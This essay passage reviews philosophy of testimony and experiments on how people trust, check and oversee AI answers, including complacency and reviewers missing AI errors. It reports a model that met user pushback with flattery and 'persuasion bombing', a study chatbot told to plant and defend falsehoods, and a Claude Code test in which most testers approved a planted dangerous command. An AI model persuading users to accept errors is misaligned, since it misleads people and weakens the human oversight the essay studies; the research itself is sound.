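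It is also disputed whether models are subject to anything equivalent to the norm of truth-telling. Herbert's norm works through guilt, resentment and the loss of friends or standing. A chatbot doesn't lose friends when it gives a false answer. After ChatGPT invented court cases in 2023, the judge fined the lawyers who had relied on it. Any penalty on the chatbot's side falls on the company, which may lose customers or face bad publicity and can then change the model.

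Grodniewicz's argument might carry over to companies, since it requires only that some people catch errors and that whoever is responsible faces consequences. Journalists and testing firms can act as the vigilant listeners. Scores improved between rounds of both Oumi's and the BBC's tests, although the tests can't show that outside criticism was the reason.

There are two reasons to expect AI to face less pressure to be accurate than people do. When people catch a neighbour lying, they tell others, but a user who notices an error in a private chat usually doesn't. Companies also want satisfied customers, but customers may not be able to tell when answers are wrong, in which case they reward a convincing answer as much as a correct one.

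Burge's principle covers "something" presented as true, so its wording doesn't exclude a machine. But Burge relies on intelligible speech being a sign of a rational source, and Magnus denies that fluent text from a language model is evidence of knowledge. If Magnus is right, the user can't infer much about the source from an answer being intelligible. One could reply that the model learned from text written by rational people, but the invented court cases count against this because they were intelligible too.

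Fricker's default trust in strangers doesn't easily extend to chatbots either. She lets people assume that a stranger is right about everyday matters only because everyone knows that people nearly always are, and she says the assumption would lapse in a community where they weren't. Nobody grows up with comparable knowledge of chatbots, which sometimes fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. By Fricker's standard, a user would need to know specifically what the system is good at before trusting its answers.

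A track record would help, but Fricker thinks it is better to understand why a speaker said something. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from experience to expect food from the farmer, who one day kills it. A chicken that understood the farmer's plans wouldn't have been surprised. Most people who use a chatbot don't understand why it gives the answers it does and can only extrapolate from earlier ones.

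Chatbot users also have less of the background knowledge that Fricker relies on in her reply to the experiments. A chatbot has no overalls or spanner to show what it knows about, and it discusses car engines and earthquakes in much the same voice. Magnus argues more generally that familiar ways of judging a source fail for chatbots. Like Ella after the move, users rely on skills that worked on the people they grew up with.

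### Testimony, instruments and safety

Some of these difficulties would disappear if a chatbot's answers weren't testimony. Fricker's definition requires the hearer to understand the speaker as a person who has beliefs and is deliberately asserting something, so it excludes someone who treats speakers as barometers, learning only that certain sounds go with certain facts. Iizuka's comparison suggests that chatbot answers are testimony, since users can take a chatbot's reply at face value just as they can a friend's. If answers are more like readings from an instrument, users can't appeal to a right to trust speakers. They need some reason to think the instrument works, though a reputable maker's tests might provide one, as they do for a thermometer.

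Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that chatbots fail in both cases. Trusting a person involves more than relying on them. A customer who doesn't trust a careless tax adviser may still rely on the adviser's work because the adviser's boss checks it. Pritchard argues that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what they say. He adapts an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on the lessons, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of them would feel betrayed on learning that she didn't believe what she taught.

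Pritchard argues that generative AI can't meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding what it produces. He therefore groups it with thermometers rather than with liars, because liars have beliefs. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether AI understands, and the works he cites for his view date from 2019 to 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. His other argument doesn't depend on whether AI understands.

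That argument concerns trust in objects, which Pritchard thinks requires safety. An outcome is safe if it couldn't easily have been different. A person watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, while a person dangling from its balcony isn't, even if they hold on. A belief can be safe without being sensitive. If Anna would never dream of lying, her co-worker's belief about the dentist is safe, even though she would have fooled the co-worker if she had lied.

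Safety also differs from a high success rate. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but no skydiver should trust it. He accepts that generative AI may be highly reliable in the same sense, but still concludes that trusting it doesn't lead to knowledge, because it is an unsafe source.

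Some test results suggest that correct AI answers can be fragile. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the five best models failed about one group of questions in seven when they had to be right every time, so some of their correct answers could evidently have been wrong. But the models answered most groups correctly every time. Safety may therefore vary between kinds of question, as accuracy does, in which case a single verdict on generative AI would be too broad.

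Fricker thinks that listeners in ordinary life might easily encounter false statements, so much of what people learn from each other would also fail a strict safety test. In the same essay, she argues that this requirement may be too strong for testimony and proposes a modified version of reliabilism.

### What each side must show

Anyone who defends default trust in a chatbot has to show that it is accurate on the kind of question the user is asking, since a chatbot can be accurate on average but unreliable on a particular subject. They also have to explain what will keep it accurate if most users never check. Conscience and reputation do this for people, but a chatbot would need something like outside testing with consequences for the company. If knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, they need evidence that the chatbot would give the same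 correct answer if asked again or in slightly different words.

Pritchard, by contrast, needs to show that chatbots are less safe than the human informants from whom people ordinarily gain knowledge, or else accept that people know much less than they think.

Those who say users must monitor need to name a kind of monitoring that works. In the previous section's calculations, judging answers by appearance barely improved the share of true beliefs, so an argument from reliability would have to depend on checking, which takes time and which few people do. They could instead argue that monitoring is valuable for another reason, such as making the user a more responsible thinker. But then they would have to explain why Polyanna is any worse off than someone who believes an answer after looking it over and noticing nothing wrong.

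## Whether users adjust to how accurate a system is

Someone with no idea how accurate a chatbot is might go on accepting 95% of its answers while its accuracy fell from 99% to 60%. A smaller share of the answers they accepted would then be true, even though their behaviour hadn't changed. A fall in that share therefore doesn't show whether people use a system less when it makes more mistakes.

In experiments, people use a system less when it is less accurate, but they usually adjust less than the difference in accuracy warrants. To adjust, they need to see the system's errors or be told how accurate it is.

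### Watching a system make mistakes

People can at least tell a terrible system from a good one. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared versions of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The versions were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, and the more accurate a version was, the more people trusted it.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested smaller differences in accuracy and measured what people would pay. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, such as a row of boxes joined by arrows. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of what someone wanted and that person's written request, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, depending on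 the participant's group.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Because a higher bid didn't raise the price, participants did best by bidding what they thought the tool was worth. On average, people bid 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

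Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had a reason to bid less, because they now had to write the requests themselves and might write bad ones. But if they had lowered every bid by the same proportion for this reason, a bid of 27 cents after one error would have become 15 cents after five. The actual bids fell half as much. Ten diagrams are a small sample, though, so people who already had a view of AI tools were right not to rely entirely on what they had just seen.

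The experiment also made the tool's accuracy unusually easy to learn. A wrong diagram is easy to spot beside the sketch, and participants saw a summary of the tool's failures before they bid. By contrast, a reader who saw Google's wrong date for the Bob Marley museum would learn nothing about the system's accuracy unless they later came across the right date.

Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, and the researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more. In a follow-up analysis,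 people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

Because these bids are averages, they don't show whether people learned to avoid the tool for the kind of diagram it got wrong. Learning this would help them more than losing confidence in the tool overall.

### The same accuracy, but different trust

People can form different impressions of two equally accurate systems. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people how an AI had classified 14 images. Some participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and others played a social media moderator protecting children from harmful pictures. The AI made no errors for some participants and one for the rest. The error was always a false alarm,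 but it could be mild or severe and could come first, last or at a random point.

Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Those who saw a severe error on the last image gave it 2.72 on average, compared with 3.35 for those who saw a mild error there. One participant wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences were clearest in the military setting, and no comparison within the social media setting was statistically reliable.

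It makes sense to care about how severe an error is, since one disastrous error can outweigh many correct answers. Caring about its timing is harder to justify, because an error on the last image lowers the classifier's accuracy no more than an error on the first. Several people who saw an early mistake in the social media setting said they came to view the classifier more favorably as it got later images right. A chatbot user's opinion may similarly depend on how recently they noticed an error.

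When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who saw no errors, the severity and timing of the errors each still mattered, but the evidence that they reinforced each other was weaker. The study measured trust, and someone who rates their trust in a classifier at 2.72 out of 5 might still use it.

### Telling people how accurate a system is

A company or regulator could publish a system's accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show, *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch.

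The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half the participants learned its accuracy before deciding. Nobody found out whether a particular guess was right. The table shows how often people replaced their own guess with the AI's, and how much their accuracy changed between their first and final guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
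|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people followed the worst version almost as often as the best. They could rely only on their expectations, and all three groups expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. Disclosing its accuracy reduced switching to the two weaker versions but made no reliable difference for the best one, which was about as accurate as people expected. The two-point changes in the middle row are too small to be reliable.

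The transcripts for the worst AI were also harder for people, who got only 28% of them right by themselves. This complicates comparisons between rows, but everyone within a row read the same transcripts, so the effect of disclosure is clear.

People still adjusted too little after they were told how accurate the AI was. An AI that picks the right contestant 20% of the time does worse than random guessing, which succeeds a third of the time. Each of the two contestants it didn't pick had, on average, a 40% chance of being the honest one. People who knew the AI's accuracy still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts, perhaps because they thought these were among the ones it got right.

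Those who knew that their AI was right 60% of the time made the opposite mistake. Their final guesses were right 46% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying the AI. They were about 60% confident in their own first guesses, although people given those transcripts got only 37% right. Someone who expects to be right about 60% of the time has little reason to defer to an AI that is right equally often.

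*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two tasks that such experiments often mix together. People have to form a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and then make the best decision given that belief. Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy went wrong mainly at the first task. The other participants were told the AI's accuracy, but they still had to compare it with their own ability, which they overestimated.

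He, Buijsman and Gadiraju report a similar difficulty in experiments where people predicted whether loan applicants would qualify. They used familiar analogies to explain the AI's stated accuracy, but participants still didn't rely on the AI appropriately. They suspect participants used the AI too little because they overrated their own ability at the task. If so, explaining the AI's accuracy more clearly would not address the cause.

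Practice at a task may help people judge both themselves and the AI. Tse, Hanaki and Mao gave people an algorithm's forecast and let them submit any number as their own. Without a practice stage, people relied about equally on a good algorithm and a poor one. People's expectations of an AI can also stay higher than its performance justifies. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) found that people would pay more for an AI detector's help than for other people's help in spotting machine-written passages in news articles. The AI helped no more than people did, and it did worse than people on articles written with the more advanced of two language models.

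### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

People often have to choose between several AI products without knowing which are good. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recreated this choice in a small market with 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review that might be fake. They could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time unaided.

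Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants weren't told how many, but they learned after every round whether the answer was right. By the figures above, a system picked at random would be right about 68% of the time if three were bad and 23% if nine were. A typical person with no other information should therefore have delegated every decision when three were bad and none when nine were.

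Some groups saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. Across both kinds of group, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction, but far too little. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve much over the 30 rounds.

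The labels had no reliable effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems in the pool, participants who saw labels earned more, by the equivalent of about 1.2 correct answers every ten rounds. With six bad systems, the gain was about 0.8 of a correct answer. With nine, it was too small to be reliable, because most of the high-scoring systems were bad.

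Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, which they could identify with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to the good system, and so missed out on about five correct answers each over the 30 rounds. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

The pool changed after every round, so participants could learn how common bad systems were but couldn't become familiar with any one system. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has a better chance of learning its strengths, at least until the company replaces the model. But participants received immediate and reliable feedback, which chatbot users seldom get. They also decided whether to delegate before seeing an answer, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated an answer that looked wrong.

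Across these experiments, people rely too little on systems that are much better than they are and too much on systems that are worse. Their use of AI therefore varies less than its accuracy does, especially when they can't see its errors.

### Complacency

It makes sense to use a system more because it is accurate. But people may also pay less attention to its answers and then notice a smaller share of its mistakes. Researchers call this complacency.

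In the classic experiment, published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, participants flew a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed one, and the participants were supposed to catch it. They missed many more of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. This complacency appeared only when they had other tasks to do besides watching the gauges.

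Freel and colleagues cite other work by Parasuraman in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

Like the busy participants, chatbot users are usually trying to do something else, such as finish an essay or plan a trip, and looking for errors competes with that work. But anyone who looked at a failed gauge could see that it had failed. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer looks just like a right one, so paying more attention to the answer may not reveal the mistake.

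Nosrati and Motaghi (2025), in *The AI Complacency Model*, propose that a person who thinks a generative AI system is reliable stops examining its output systematically and relies on mental shortcuts instead, becoming less vigilant and performing worse. How far this goes depends on what the person knows, how much information they can process and how much time they have.

This is a theory, and Nosrati and Motaghi present no data to test it. The four-week study of news judgments is loosely consistent with it, because about a fifth of participants gradually came to accept the AI's guidance passively. But that study didn't compare a more accurate chatbot with a less accurate one. A direct test would give some people an assistant that was right 90% of the time and others one that was right 99% of the time, then compare the share of errors each group caught. Anthis and colleagues varied accuracy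 but measured what people would pay to use the tool. Complacency is therefore well supported for people supervising machines, and plausible but much less certain for people reading AI answers.

### Missing what is rare

People can also miss rare errors even when they are looking for them. Airport screeners and radiologists, for example, miss a larger share of weapons or tumours when these are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

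*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what proportion of each batch was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, they missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

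The students hadn't necessarily become worse at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. When a cell could be either, someone who knows that nine in ten are healthy will reasonably guess "healthy". This habit raises the total number of correct judgments, as it does for listeners who guess that a speaker is honest. But it is a bad one when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with cancer.

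Combining several people's judgments doesn't always reduce misses. When Epping and colleagues combined the judgments of seven students by majority vote, the group missed more of the cancerous cells in the 10% condition than the average student. Voting improves accuracy when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, the majority will usually miss it.

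The same paper reports a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images came with feedback on the right answer. The researchers varied only the share of these feedback images that showed cancerous cells, which was either 20% or 50%. In the images without feedback, 20% of the cells were cancerous for every participant.

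When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the feedback images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. They had become readier to say "cancerous" because they had recently seen more examples, even though the cells they were judging were no more likely to be cancerous than before.

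The researchers also had some participants estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous. They averaged nine people's estimates and corrected statistically for the tendency to guess too low, which reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The estimates evidently contained useful information that yes-or-no answers would have left out.

If the prevalence effect applies to AI answers, a more accurate chatbot would make its users more willing to accept all its answers, right or wrong, so both h and f in the earlier formula would rise. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted when they received rewards and feedback, but their assistant was wrong about half the time and the feedback let them discover this. People might therefore catch a smaller share of the wrong answers from an assistant that was wrong only one time in ten.

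That is still an inference from people labelling images of cells. The labellers knew what they were looking for and judged every image, whereas most chatbot users aren't looking for errors. The prevalence effect is most likely to matter for people whose job is to review AI output, such as an editor checking hundreds of machine-written summaries.

### When checking is worth the time

Checking less as a system improves can also be a reasonable decision. A check takes time whether or not the answer is wrong, but it saves the user from a loss only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. It is worth doing on average when:

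loss from the error × (1 − b) × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the system is right 90% of the time, a check has a 10% × 80% = 8% chance of finding an error, so checking saves time on average only if an uncaught error would waste more than 2 ÷ 0.08 = 25 minutes. If the system is right 99% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8% and the threshold rises to 250 minutes.

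| System's accuracy | Chance that a check finds an error | Loss above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 16% | 12.5 minutes |
| 90% | 8% | 25 minutes |
| 97% | 2.4% | 83 minutes |
| 99% | 0.8% | 250 minutes |

Telling a friend the wrong opening year for a museum does almost no harm, so the year isn't worth checking at any accuracy in the table. Relying on the wrong opening hours might waste a four-hour trip, so a two-minute check would be worthwhile if the system were right 97% of the time, but not quite worthwhile at 99%. A wrong drug dose could do far more harm than the loss of 250 minutes, so a dose is worth checking even with a very accurate system.

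The formula should use the system's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. A system that is right 97% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time about breaking news, which would lower the threshold from 83 minutes to 12.5. Someone who goes by the overall figure will check too few of the answers that need it.

An answer's appearance can help a user decide whether to check it, even though it is a poor guide to what to believe. The user in the example of a thousand answers rejected 65, of which 20 (31%) were wrong, so checking one of these is worthwhile if the error would waste more than about 8 minutes. Of the 935 answers the user accepted, 80 were wrong, and the threshold is about 29 minutes. A vague doubt can be a good reason to look an answer up, though not to reject it. Looking answers up would also help the user recover some of the 45 correct ones they rejected, a benefit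 that the formula leaves out.

The formula also leaves out some losses. A check may be inconclusive, as it could easily have been for the museum's date, or may even persuade the user to abandon a correct answer. More importantly, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one the error harms. A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases risks a fine, but the client may lose the case. People who count only their own losses will check less than they should.

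Low rates of checking don't by themselves show that people are complacent. Researchers would also need to know how much harm an error would have done and how likely a check was to catch it. Never checking may be a good use of someone's time for trivia but probably isn't for medical advice.

### Fewer missed errors but a larger share

A more accurate system can leave its users with fewer false beliefs even as they become worse at catching its errors. The table below compares three users who each ask 1,000 questions, with checking rates invented for illustration. Each check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the users believe everything they don't check.

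| System's accuracy | Answers checked (invented) | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors missed | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 100 | 24 | 76 | 76% | 10 hours |
| 97% | 15% | 30 | 3.6 | 26.4 | 88% | 5 hours |
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 96% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The user of the most accurate system misses nearly every error. But they end up with about an eighth as many false beliefs as the user of the least accurate system, and spend a sixth as much time checking. For most everyday purposes, they are better off. A study that reported only the share of errors missed would make them look the most careless of the three.

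However, the number of missed errors could rise if users checked much less after a small improvement. The first user misses 76 errors with a system that is right 90% of the time. If the system improved to 92% and the user stopped checking, they would save ten hours but miss all 80 of its errors, leaving them with more false beliefs than before. Without checking, accuracy would have to exceed 92.4% for the user to miss fewer than 76.

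People may also ask more questions as a system gets better. If the third user asked 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 and still checked 5% of the answers, they would miss 96 errors, more than the first user did. They would also gain thousands more true beliefs, so whether they were better off would depend on what they asked and how much harm the errors did.

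## Who checks AI answers, and whether checking helps

The users in that last table each check a fixed share of their answers, but real people may tend to check either every answer or none. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot to help answer them. Of these people, 82 also looked at an ordinary web page for every question, and 63 never opened one.

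The questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, had definite answers. The chatbot's answers appeared automatically, and half of those each person saw were right. A button on the page ran a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

This set-up probably encouraged checking. Searching took one click, and participants had installed the extension themselves, so they knew the researchers would see which pages they visited. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

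Afterwards, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Their accounts don't match the log very well.

| | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened non-AI pages, according to the log | 82 | 54 | 63 |
| Checked, by their own account | 33 | 115 | 51 (didn't mention checking) |

The two rows measure slightly different things. Someone may check constantly without thinking to mention it, some people checked with another AI tool instead, and the log doesn't record whether anyone read a page. Still, 115 people described checking only when they saw a reason to, but the log shows only 54 who opened web pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 opened them either every time or never. People seem to think they choose case by case when they are mostly following a habit.

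### What predicts checking

People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. The wording of the question and the chatbot's tone made no reliable difference either. But people who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions.

Yazan and colleagues treat this as the effect of trust that people had before the task, but they measured trust afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot making three mistakes might well have reported less trust. But if the mistakes had lowered trust, people should have checked more as the mistakes accumulated, and they didn't. Prior trust is therefore the likelier explanation, though this doesn't rule out the other.

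People also opened more non-AI pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. The order of events is a bigger problem here, because they rated the difficulty after answering, and a search that contradicted the chatbot would have made the question look harder. The ratings were also a poor guide to whether the chatbot was right. People who rated a question as hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were slightly less likely to answer correctly overall.

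Half the participants used a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. The warm one gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth didn't affect checking, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. They stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for correct answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it's right or wrong. That would raise both h and f in the earlier formula and leave the share of true beliefs roughly unchanged. Participants with the warm chatbot didn't get significantly fewer questions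 right. People also rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the study compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one.

### When a second source repeats the error

People who opened more non-AI pages didn't answer more questions correctly. The choice of questions explains a good deal of this result. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which websites conflict, and for each one they gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, Colombia is second to Brazil in plant species, but when the chatbot named Venezuela, a participant who checked Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries would have found Venezuela ranked above Colombia.

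Checking an answer against a second source helps much less if that source tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a user checks 1,000 answers from the assistant that gets 900 right, and the second source confirms 90% of the correct ones. If it also confirms 10 of the 100 wrong answers, 810 of the 820 confirmed answers are right, or 98.8%. If it confirms 50 of the wrong answers because it and the assistant draw on the same muddled web pages, only 94.2% of the confirmed answers are right. The multiplier falls from 9 to 1.8, not much better than people managed without an outside source when they had rewards and feedback.

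Participants also said they settled on an answer mainly because sources agreed. The chatbot's answer always came first, so they may have stopped searching after finding just one page that agreed with it.

People who tended to consult other AI tools, including other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall. Yazan and colleagues suggest using these tools to check answers, since they can read and combine many pages quickly. Their own data support this only weakly, because people did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. If a second chatbot had been correcting the first one's errors, accuracy should have been higher on those questions. People who consult several AI tools may also be good at judging answers. Or they may have turned to a second chatbot mainly when they were stuck, which would hide some of the benefit.

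### Signs of overreliance in what people do

A page visit is weak evidence of what someone does with the answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with a chatbot in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Participants ranked survival gear for the moon or a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The chatbot was instructed to insert plausible falsehoods and defend them if challenged.

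Software grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity. The researchers then compared the groups with how much the chatbot's errors had affected people's finished work, and found five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, unedited | Pasted one to three times, sometimes editing |
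| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Pattern absent | Read the task through before starting |
| Returning to the chatbot | Survival gear | Went back for item after item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Article | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating | Survival gear | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

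The last pattern is the most interesting, although it rests on only nine people, who had noticed that something might be wrong. The chatbot's planted errors included the claim that matches are crucial on the moon, and one question in the log was "But there is no air on the moon?" In Levine's terms, a trigger had ended default acceptance. But these people took their doubts back to the chatbot, and one reported that after a discussion, "it convinced me".

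Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back, the more the model used flattery and other persuasive techniques, a pattern the researchers called "persuasion bombing".

Liu and colleagues hope that software could one day spot such patterns as they happen and prompt the user to slow down. The patterns are only correlations, though, and a tight deadline could produce most of them. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Someone who pastes a paragraph unedited may trust it, or may just want to finish on time.

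### When reviewing is the job

Organisations often promise that a person will review AI output. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested such reviewers on a task where the correct answer was easy to work out. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's five answers, a list marking each one right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and 5 was too harsh, while others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and 5 was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

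When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

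The errors that remained under either label are arguably more worrying than the 22% that has attracted the attention. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. Those who thought a colleague had been too harsh were still off by nearly half as much, even though they could see the marked list. Some may have felt that a grade shouldn't depend only on the number of right answers, though the effect of the label held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

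In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why a harsh grade from an AI is harder to overrule: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether it was harsh or lenient, although the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. On the whole, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, but this general scepticism evidently didn't make them correct the particular mistake in front of them.

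The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but was not clear among the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to say that teachers who are confident with technology make worse reviewers. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it.

In hospitals, a wrong AI prediction can mislead a nurse who would otherwise have made the right judgment. Researchers at Ohio State University developed a method called Joint Activity Testing to look for this. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* explains that what matters is how well the person and the machine perform together. The researchers give people a range of cases, including some where the AI does well and some where it does badly, and report the results separately.

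*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they had no AI help, and sometimes they saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or both. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

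The fall can exceed 100% because the baseline is how well people told emergencies from other cases unaided. Suppose their average worry was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and a fall of 120% would leave them slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

These figures show that participants couldn't be relied on to catch bad predictions, which misled them on cases that people handled easily without AI. The figures don't show whether the tool did more harm than good overall, because they describe only its best and worst predictions, not how often it was badly wrong.

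Experts can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which makes agreement between the two look more convincing than it is. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

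### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

All of these are experiments, but there is also some evidence from everyday work with Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for users. By default, it used to ask permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file, though users could switch to automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. It would be easy to conclude that experienced users had stopped paying attention. But they also interrupted the program more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the program starts until it stops.)

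Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. Suppose one programmer approves 200 commands in an afternoon and reads almost none of them, while another lets the program run, stops it when it starts editing the wrong file, and tests the result before using it. The first programmer would look far more careful if we measured oversight by counting approvals.

Individual approvals seem to be a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone is little evidence of careless checking. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

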